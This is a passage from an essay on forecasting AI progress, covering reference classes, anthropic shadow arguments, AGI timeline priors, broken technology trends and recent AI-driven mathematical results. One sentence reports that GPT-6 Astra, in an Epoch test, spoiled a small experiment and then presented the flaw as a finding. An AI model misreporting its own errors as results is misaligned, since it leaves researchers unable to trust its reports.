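The same reasoning can excuse any failed prediction of disaster, so we need a way to tell warnings that worked from false alarms. One way is to look at places that did less in response. Before 2000, programmers around the world fixed software that stored years as two digits and might have confused 2000 with 1900. The work cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and very little went wrong. But Italy and Russia started late, spent much less, and also had few problems. This suggests that some of the spending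 was unnecessary and the worst predictions were exaggerated. The comparison is imperfect because those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. Some systems also did fail. In Sheffield, England, a date error caused a hospital computer to miscalculate more than 150 pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The wording of a warning also helps us judge it. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now." New varieties of wheat and rice prevented a great deal of hunger, but the forecast was still wrong, because Ehrlich had said that such efforts would fail. Molina and Rowland, by contrast, had warned about what would happen if people kept releasing the gases, and people stopped. Most warnings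 about AI are also conditional, so they will be hard to judge fairly later unless the people who make them say now which precautions would be enough.

### Nobody records an extinction

Some people argue that prophets have always predicted the end of the world and always been wrong. Alexander notes that this doesn't cover fears such as overpopulation, which was never supposed to kill everyone, and that predictions of mass death have sometimes come true. A more basic problem is that if a prediction of human extinction had ever been right, nobody would be alive to record it.

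Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this also biases estimates of natural risks. Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes from how often past impacts and eruptions have happened. But we could only find ourselves on a planet where no such event had wiped out our ancestors, so our past may contain fewer disasters than the true risk would usually produce. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe because they contain no observers. In an earlier paper, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom wrote that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to appear, our survival can't rule out that something typically sterilizes planets like ours every thousand years.

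Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts part of this but denies that it makes the record misleading. Thomas imagines a series of generations, each of which faces a supervolcanic eruption with probability *p*. Life survives each eruption with probability *q*. The chance of reaching generation *n* after *k* eruptions, none of them fatal, is

*N* × (*pq*)^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

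where *N* is the number of ways to arrange *k* eruptions among *n* generations. Neither *N* nor *q*^*k* depends on *p*, so both cancel out when we compare one possible eruption rate with another. What remains is exactly the formula for a coin that has landed heads *k* times in *n* tosses, and the best estimate of *p* is simply the observed frequency, *k*/*n*.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each generation is either 11% or 20%, half of all eruptions would end life, and the people of generation 100 find traces of 11 eruptions. Among worlds that survive this long, 11 eruptions are about seven times as likely at the 20% rate, because the survivors tend to have had fewer eruptions than usual. This effect produces the anthropic shadow. But a world is about 130 times as likely to survive for 100 generations if the rate is 11%. Taken together, the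 evidence favours 11% by about 18 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads 11 times in 100 tosses.

Thomas compares this to fishing. If a net has six-inch holes and we catch only large fish, we learn little about whether the pond has small ones. But if we know that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. In the same way, our existence this late in Earth's history is evidence that fatal events are rare.

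A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that in a large enough universe, life would have survived on some planet whatever the risk, and its inhabitants would have found a clean record like ours. The reply depends on whether we should reason from the fact that somebody survived, which was nearly certain, or from the fact that we did. Thomas holds that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we actually have, which includes the fact that life survived on this planet. That seems right to me for ordinary evidence, though philosophers still disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence.

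If Thomas is right, failed prophecies of extinction count as evidence, even though nobody could have recorded a successful one. Suppose there have been twenty independent warnings. If each had a 50% chance of being right, our chance of surviving them all would have been about one in a million, so we can rule out a risk that high. With a 10% chance each, it would have been 12%, and with a 1% chance each, 82%. The record is therefore almost useless for telling a 1% risk from no risk, even if the old prophecies resembled warnings about AI. For asteroids, geologists can also date and measure craters, but Thomas notes that we have much less evidence about a new kind of catastrophe from a technology that is still hypothetical.

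## Which past cases is AI a case of?

Advanced AI is a new technology, a goal researchers have pursued for seventy years, and something its believers expect to transform the world. Each description puts it in a different reference class, and these classes have very different base rates. Any single event belongs to many classes, and the probability we give it depends on which class we use. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, described this difficulty in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), and philosophers now call it the *reference class problem*.

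Suppose a woman smokes and runs marathons. Of a million smokers, 30% die within twenty years, and of 100,000 marathon runners, 8% do. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Ideally that would be smokers who run marathons, but say there are only 500 of them and nobody has kept track of them. Whether all of them die or none do, the rate for runners changes by at most half a percentage point. So we could know the rates for smokers and for runners exactly and still know almost nothing about her risk of dying.

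The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a reference class affects most accounts of probability, not only the one that defines a probability as a frequency in some class. The accounts that avoid it let people hold almost any degree of belief, so they give no guidance on what to believe. Someone who refuses to put AI in a reference class therefore still needs a reason for whatever probability they give.

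### Where the method works

In an interview quoted in the Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced forecasting from similar cases to a textbook he helped write some fifty years ago. The team members all guessed that the book would take about two more years. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. This colleague said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he too guessed about two years, and the book ended up taking eight.

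Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, made this into a standard procedure. In 2002 he and two colleagues published the cost records of 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects, which had cost on average 28% more than planned. Rail projects had cost 45% more. British transport planners later adopted a table based on such records, which they could use to adjust an estimate without knowing what would go wrong. A planner who would accept a one-in-five chance of going over budget on a railway had to add 57%, which raised a £100 million estimate to £157 million.

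This works because there are many finished projects, each with an estimate and a final cost in the same units, and because planners keep making the same mistakes for the same reasons. Forecasters of human-level AI, or *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), have nothing similar. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field lacks settled forecasts to check its methods against. Even the outcome being forecast is unclear. A later survey that they cite has the same odd gap as the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Its median dates are 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all labor.

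### Reference class tennis

Forecasters call Flyvbjerg's approach the *outside view*. Someone taking the *inside view* reasons from the details of the case, as Kahneman's team did at first. In 2010 a LessWrong user called taw took the outside view of the "singularity", a runaway increase in machine intelligence. Taw grouped belief in it with other beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time, and concluded that it deserved little credence. But the 0% figure depends on how the class is worded. The Industrial Revolution produced a new world by most standards, so a class of "large changes in how people live" would include some successes.

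The economist Robin Hanson had already chosen a very different class of past cases, the rare occasions when growth sped up. The table uses his figures, and its last column divides each doubling time by the next.

| What grew | Start | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Population of human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 times |
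| Farming population | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industrial economy | About 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | 57 times by now |

If the next speed-up is of similar size, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson's own extrapolation was one to two weeks.) So this outside view suggests that growth could one day be that fast, while another makes a transformed world look absurd. But Hanson's class contains only three transitions, and the measure of growth changes from brain size to population to economic output.

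Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". He would have classed self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, both of which changed what could be made and how fast. Afterwards, people would compare AI to the origin of life if it had transformed the world abruptly, to farming if it had sped up the whole economy, and to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel if nothing had happened. They would learn which class was right only after the outcome, when they no longer needed it to make a prediction.

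Yudkowsky mainly objected to people using the outside view to end arguments. Hanson had warned that those who objected to his estimate would probably be making excuses or showing off their inside knowledge. The evidence for ignoring such objections came from experiments on everyday tasks. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with earlier work. A forecaster who asks only about those earlier essays will do well, because each new essay is much like the previous ones. Yudkowsky argued that this doesn't show we should ignore arguments about self-improving AI, which differs from farming far more than one essay differs from another.

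Hanson replied in the comments that he had discussed Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to stop the conversation. He thought inside and outside views differ only in degree. Outside views use familiar categories that other people have tested, while inside views need longer chains of reasoning with less familiar ones, such as "self-improving". He suggested looking at how well people had done with such categories in the past.

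That suggestion is sensible, but it needs its own reference class. Yudkowsky was right that the essay experiments don't settle anything about AI. He proposed reasoning about causes and making "weak, vague" predictions instead. Such predictions are hard to score, so a reader would have trouble telling whether he predicted better than Hanson. Hanson's three transitions do at least show that growth can accelerate a hundredfold.

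Eleven years later the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He had heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views both included one well-known model of AI progress. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He still liked reference classes and most of the other methods, but he objected when people cited the good record of Flyvbjerg's method to support what was really a hunch. People who have to say "reference class" instead can expect to be asked which one they chose and why.

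### Several classes at once

Kokotajlo considered Davidson's forecast in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Open Philanthropy, 2021) a proper use of the method. Davidson asked what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and afterwards learned only how much effort had gone into the research and that nobody had yet built AGI.

Laplace's rule of succession, applied to 64 years of failure, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the first-year chance, *p*. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failed years is

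1 / (1/*p* + *n*).

If *p* is 1/300, for example, we can imagine 300 earlier years of research, one of them successful. Adding the seventy real years without success gives one success in 370 years, or about 0.27% a year. A *p* of 1/100 gives 0.59%, and a *p* of 1/1000 gives 0.09%. Over ten years, the chances of success are 2.6%, 5.6% and 0.9%, respectively. The highest and lowest values of *p* differ by a factor of ten, and the results still differ by a factor of more than six after seventy years of failure, so the choice of *p* matters more than the record.

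To choose it, Davidson used four reference classes. The last column of the table applies the formula to seventy failed years.

| Reference class | First-year chance | How informative Davidson thought it | Yearly chance now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | About 1/300, but anywhere from 1/3000 to 1/50 | Most | 0.27% (0.03% to 0.83%) |
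| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat | Below 0.50% |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300 | Weakly | Below 0.59%, or 0.27% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least | 0.42% |

The reference class most relevant to AI has some of the worst data. It includes eleven scientific and technological achievements with a median completion time of 75 years, and Davidson had to adjust for having listed only successes. Mathematical conjectures have the best data because someone had counted how long they stayed open, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. The count also dates from when only people proved conjectures.

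Davidson put *p* between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, which gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting each increase in researchers' work or computing power as a trial, instead of each year, raised this to 8% or 15%, because both were growing quickly. A weighted mixture of these versions gave 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

A commenter on Open Philanthropy's summary of the report defended Laplace's rule, arguing that the founders of AI really had been very optimistic. We know that AGI is hard partly because they failed, the commenter said, so starting with a low chance might count their failure twice. Davidson conceded that knowledge of the failure could have influenced the chosen range, but he also argued against the optimistic starting point. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. If we also assume, as Laplace's rule implies, that AGI would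 come almost at once if it were possible, decades of failure raise the chance that it is impossible above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If we instead start with a first-year chance of 1/100, the failures are less surprising, so the chance that AGI is impossible rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

Davidson called all four arguments weak, but hoped that together they could still narrow the range. This is reasonable only if their errors are fairly independent. The same person chose all four classes, partly because they yielded usable numbers, and decided how to read each of them. The model also deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems have become. That made it a useful starting point in 2021, but it now omits most of what we know.

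### When no class seems to fit

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that there is no suitable reference class for human extinction caused by AI. In their view, analysts choose the class by intuition, and the resulting probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Their argument is stronger for extinction than it would be for AGI, because Davidson could find past technologies that people had tried to build and eventually built, while there is no past case of a species being wiped out by a machine it invented.

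Defenders of such estimates can use Hájek's point to reply that a government that does nothing about a risk is treating it as small, and that this judgment has no reference class behind it either. This doesn't make an estimate of 1% or 20% more reliable, but a government that throws out the estimates still has to decide what to do about the risk. Sarma and colleagues suggest planning for AI as defense planners do for a war over Taiwan, by preparing for any scenario that is plausible and serious enough, without first agreeing on its probability. But somebody still has to decide which scenarios are plausible, and people who disagree about the reference class will probably disagree about that too.

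Fisher and Severini trace such disagreements to people's views of history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity in the mid-2040s, took much of his data from Modis, the forecaster who thought internet adoption would level off at 72%. Modis believes Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but thinks a steeper one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. People can therefore look at the same data and expect deep learning to flatten if they regard it as a single technology, or expect a successor if they regard it as one stage in a long series.

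Other forecasters have tried to avoid the argument over curves by asking experts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014) and used surveys instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences organized by the researchers who ran the surveys. Fisher and Severini therefore suspect that many respondents already shared Kurzweil's view of history, in which case the survey results partly reflected that view.

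Fisher and Severini also say that scientific proof can't settle the main questions dividing the camps, including whether technological progress will be exponential. That seems too strong. Nobody can prove which curve progress will follow over the next century, but Modis's 72% was easy to check.

### From mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about AI largely because of one comparison. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, November 2026) predicts that AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main example is mathematics. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad,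 and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

Patel gives a reason to expect AI research to follow. Mathematicians want to understand things as well as settle conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training method works, and they can use it without a theory of why it does. A system that combines known ideas and tries thousands of them might therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

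He doesn't extend the argument to every job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work, and says today's models are held back by how poorly they learn.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an explosion in AI ability before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His forecasts have changed too. On an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said AGI was about three decades away.

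Mathematics would be the right comparison only if ideas in AI research were nearly as easy to test as proofs are to check. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and conclusively. Testing a training method takes chips and time, and a method that helps in a small run may not help in a large one. Suppose a company can test 1,000 ideas a month and one in fifty works, so it finds twenty improvements. If an AI produced a hundred times as many ideas of the same quality, the company would still find only twenty, because it could still test only 1,000. If the AI could instead pick out the ideas that work before they were tested, the company would find 1,000 improvements.

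So a lot depends on whether AI is good at choosing what to try. Success in mathematics is weak evidence of that, because people usually chose the problems. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions, and replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good reply for problems that somebody has already stated precisely, but it is less convincing for experiments. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra spoiled a small experiment on other models and then reported the flaw as a finding.

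Patel also argues that AI research has plenty of easy discoveries left. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. According to an AI researcher he knows, people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas. That may be true, but it is one case, chosen because the combination worked. A researcher in 2015 would also have faced many combinations that did not work.

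Even if AI became as good at AI research as it is at mathematics, an explosion would also require each improvement to speed up the next. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether this would happen. In an example with invented numbers, the first doubling in the quality of AI software takes six months. If each later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about nineteen months. If each takes 20% more time, because the easy ideas have been used up, they take thirteen years. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by economists which found that the output of a given amount of research effort halves about every 13 years. If AI is a case of research in general, this suggests that improvements will get harder to find, although AI could also add far more effort than any field has had before. Mathematics is little help here, because proving one conjecture doesn't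 usually make the AI better at proving the next.

Some evidence comes from AI research itself, so it doesn't depend on a comparison with past cases. Patel cites METR, an organization that tests AI systems, which concluded that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI's help. Anthropic also reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But even if Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

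The METR finding is better evidence for Patel's forecast than the Millennium Prize problem, but both concern well-specified tasks. A company could test the rest of the argument by having AI systems and its best researchers each choose a hundred ideas in advance, giving both the same amount of computing power, and counting how many of each group's ideas improve a full-sized training run.

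## When do long-standing patterns break?

Anyone who extends a curve into the future assumes that whatever drove it will keep working. For about thirty years, chip designers could rely on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. If designers shrink every dimension of a transistor (a tiny electrical switch) by a factor of *k* and lower its voltage by the same factor, it switches *k* times as fast and uses 1/*k*² as much power and area. A chip of the same size can therefore hold more transistors and run faster without getting hotter.

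Intel's 8086 chip, the ancestor of most PC processors, ran at 5 megahertz (million cycles a second) in 1978. By 2004 the company's Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (billion cycles a second), so speeds had doubled every 2.7 years. At that pace they would have reached about 620 gigahertz by 2024. Intel's fastest desktop chip that year reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

Dennard's rule failed because designers couldn't keep lowering the voltage. A transistor never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows roughly tenfold each time designers lower its switching threshold by a tenth of a volt. The 1974 paper had noted that this relationship doesn't change as transistors shrink. By the early 2000s, leakage wasted a large share of a chip's power. Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned in 2001 that, on current trends, chips would soon give off as much heat for their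 size as a nuclear reactor. Intel still planned a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 and didn't cancel it until October 2004.

Under *Moore's law*, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and that pattern continued. The Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip of 2024 had 208 billion, on two joined pieces of silicon. Designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once. This hardly helps with a task whose steps must happen in order, but training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. Sutton's argument from cheaper computation therefore still held after Dennard scaling ended, though it might not have if AI had needed one very fast processor.

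### Airliners and medicines

The Douglas DC-3, a propeller airliner of the mid-1930s, cruised at about 200 miles per hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at about 600. Today's airliners fly slightly slower than the 707 could, although a straight line through those two earlier speeds would reach nearly 1,800 miles per hour by 2023.

Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 660 miles per hour at cruising altitude. Engineers could overcome this drag, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and most passengers preferred a cheaper ticket. The United States had also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise.

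According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the aircraft speed record rose by about 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when a British research jet called the Fairey Delta 2 broke it by a wide margin. The record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year until 1976. Its growth rate thus increased eightfold shortly before airliner speeds stopped rising, because air forces would pay almost any price for speed and airlines would not. The record also stopped rising after an American spy plane reached 2,193 miles per hour in 1976, a speed no crewed jet has officially beaten.

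In drug discovery, the long-standing pattern was decline. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. They called this *Eroom's law*, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Researchers' tools improved enormously over the same period. DNA sequencing, for example, became more than a billion times faster.

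Scannell and colleagues gave several explanations. A new drug has to be better than the ones doctors already prescribe, many of which have become very cheap. Regulators ask for more evidence after each disaster and seldom ask for less later. Companies also put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules for a single effect.

The fall in new drugs per research dollar had already stopped when it was named Eroom's law in 2012. In 2020 Scannell and other colleagues reported that output per dollar had been rising since about 2010. American regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 59 in 2018. Scannell and his colleagues attribute the rise to better knowledge of which molecules in the body to target, and to a shift toward rare diseases and cancers, where there is less competition and trials can be smaller. Some of the improvement therefore comes from counting drugs without regard to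 how many patients they treat, since a drug for 5,000 patients adds as much to the total as one for 50 million.

### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

These cases are memorable because the trends broke, so we can't use them to estimate how often trends break. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, looked for a general answer in the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and dozens of industrial chemicals. For various past dates, they made a forecast by extending the trend in the data up to then, and compared it with what happened.

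Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock of typical size *K*, and the shocks accumulate. Suppose a forecaster estimates the average change from *m* years of data and projects it *t* years ahead. The *t* shocks still to come add *K*²*t* to the expected squared error. The estimated slope is also wrong by about *K*/√*m* a year, which grows to *Kt*/√*m* after *t* years and adds *K*²*t*²/*m*. Together that gives

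squared error = *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

Ten years ahead, a forecaster with ten years of data should expect an error of √20 times *K*, or about 4.5*K*. With forty years of data it is √12.5 times *K*, or about 3.5*K*. Even an endless record would leave 3.2*K*, because past data contain no information about future shocks. (The full formula multiplies the squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), because *K* is itself an estimate. That raises the two figures to about 5.1*K* and 3.6*K*.)

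A record four times as long reduces the error by only about a fifth. Laplace's rule gives more weight to long records. Under this rule, a pattern that has held for ten years has an 11/12 chance of holding for another year, and one that has held for forty years has a 41/42 chance.

The error matters less when the trend is fast compared with its fluctuations. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years, and *K* was 0.24. The formula implies a 148-fold fall over the next ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 2.3 either way, so a forecaster could be very confident of a large drop. The price of aluminium fell by only about 2% a year over forty years, with a *K* of 0.08. The formula implies an 18% fall over the next ten years, with a typical error of about a third, so the price could easily rise.

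Actual forecast errors were somewhat larger than the simplest formula implies, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond extended the model to allow for this, and found that errors grew with time much as the extended model predicted. They acknowledged that some of the trends broke, but found that breaks were "not so large and so common" as to make forecasting impossible.

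Farmer and Lafond's sample, however, favours technologies that succeeded. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs weren't clearly falling, including nuclear power, whose costs had been rising. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. The original 66 were those for which they could find data, and decades of price records seldom exist for products that nobody bought. They report that leaving out various items made little difference to the results, but that check can't account for technologies that never entered the database. Their error formula is probably most useful to someone who already has good reason to think that a trend will continue.

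Adding a cause to the model doesn't necessarily help much. One popular explanation for falling costs is that producers find savings as they make more of something. Under *Wright's law*, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that forecasts based on production were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time, and that the two usually erred in the same direction.

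The calendar rule and Wright's law make nearly the same predictions while production grows steadily, so knowing the cause of a trend helps a forecaster little until that cause changes. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and total production has doubled every three years. Both rules then predict a 20% cut every three years. Now suppose the factories have made 30 million units and output levels off at 10 million a year. The next doubling takes three years, the one after that six, and the third twelve. Over those 21 years, the calendar rule predicts seven 20% cuts, for a total drop of 79%, while Wright's law predicts three, for a total drop of 49%.

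### Jumps

Some trends break by jumping far ahead in a single step. To count such cases, AI Impacts examined 38 trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives, and measured each jump by how many years early it came. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine reaches 800 today, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year jump.

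Ten events caused clear jumps in at least one trend, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 others caused smaller or less clear jumps. Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest. Per unit of weight, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

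Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large and clear jump. This is an upper limit for technology in general, since the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and assumes that a third of them would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, for a rate of 8%. Large jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of a trend's history, but they accounted for about 14% of all the progress. A forecaster who ignored them would have been right almost every year but would have missed that share of the progress.

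The size of a jump depends on which trend you compare it with. When Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* appeared in the 1850s, it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following a steeper curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and compared with that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Shipbuilders then took about forty years to build a larger ship.

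Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, argues that one of the ten large jumps could have been foreseen. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, which could carry a weapon across the Atlantic at around 10,000 knots, a speed about 500 years ahead of the trend for ships and planes. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to start at about 7,000 knots to get that far. The first one that could cross the ocean was therefore bound to be far faster than any plane, and anyone watching rockets improve could have worked this out.

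Understanding a trend can also mislead people. In 1957 physicists explained why some materials lose all electrical resistance when they are very cold, and they took their theory to rule this out at temperatures more than about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that lost all resistance at around that temperature. A year later they found another that did so at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The theory's limit applied to only one way of getting the result, as did Rutherford's calculation about firing protons at atoms.

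Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that someone should check. A jump need not lead to faster progress. The height of the tallest structure went from 13 metres to 62.5 metres with the Pyramid of Djoser and to 146.5 metres about a century later, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

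### The exponent that was expected to reach 2

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices takes up most of the computation in a neural network. The method taught in school needs about *n*³ multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method extends to larger matrices if we split each one into a 2-by-2 grid of smaller matrices, then split those in the same way. Each doubling of *n* then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the exponent falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Mathematicians wanted to know how low the exponent could go.

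| Date | Best known exponent |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 |
| 1990 | 2.376 |
| 2024 | 2.371 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

If the trend from 1969 to 1990 had continued, the exponent would have reached 2 by about 2008 and then fallen below 2, which is impossible because the answer alone contains *n*² numbers. At the average rate from 1990 to 2024, reaching 2 would take about 2,500 years.

Many researchers expected the true value to be 2 anyway, though not because of either trend. In Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), the computer scientist Chris Umans said it was hard to tell scientific thinking from wishful thinking here, and admitted he wanted the answer to be 2 because that would be beautiful.

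*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how AI-generated proofs from OpenAI arrived at a value other than 2 within about two months. A result in late September showed that the exponent is below 2.258, and another on October 2 showed that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Several mathematicians soon gave their own proofs of this, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) lays out the method in full. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. It shows that a faster method could be used to shrink certain networks, which check whether all the words in a list are different, below the minimum size set by a separate proof. OpenAI also formalized the value of 9/4 in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

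The pattern broke twice, in opposite directions. The best known exponent fell about 24 times as far in a few weeks as it had in the previous 34 years, and after the November proof it could fall no further.

Researchers understood the long plateau quite well. In 2014 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that the approach behind the records of the time could never get below 2.3725, and a wide class of variations on it could never get below 2.3078. Anyone who knew this could predict that progress would stay slow until somebody found a different approach, but not whether or when that would happen. The same problem came up in October, when Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that the new kind of argument could not get below 9/4. Based on the earlier case, a reader might have expected a third approach to do better. Only the November proof, which covers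 every method, ruled that out.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematicians used to solve famous problems slowly and fairly steadily. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that half of all notable conjectures took more than about a hundred years to resolve, and that an old conjecture was about as likely to be resolved in the next year as a new one. It used a list from Wikipedia and warns of biases. The hundred-year half-life is probably too long, since a problem that is solved quickly may never become a famous conjecture. If it is roughly right, though, mathematicians should resolve about 21 of 100 such problems in 34 years.

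djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. At the old half-life, 32 resolutions would have taken about 56 years. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's internal models.

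Luck can't explain why 32 problems were solved in six months. Even if the normal rate had been four a year, the chance of that would be about two in 10^27, assuming the problems were solved independently. The solutions weren't independent, because they shared a new cause, the latest AI models.

OpenAI's October release of results gives some idea of how that cause works. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. It solved 63% of the 372 completely and settled special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. Only 21% were counterexamples, so most of the results didn't come from finding odd exceptions.

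The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. A mathematician with that success rate might solve one famous problem in a career, because each serious attempt can take years. A company that can make 4,000 attempts in a short time gets more than 230 solutions. The number of solved problems can therefore jump even if the solver is no better than a good specialist at any one of them, though many good specialists had failed to solve some of these problems. Nobody can properly compare the model's success rate with that of specialists, since mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts.

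The new pattern can't last long on djbinder's list. At 32 every six months, the other 68 problems would be solved in about 13 months. The rate will probably fall before then, because the remaining problems are likely to be harder on average. A chart of famous problems solved per year would then decline, even if AI were still getting better at mathematics.

### A rate that tripled

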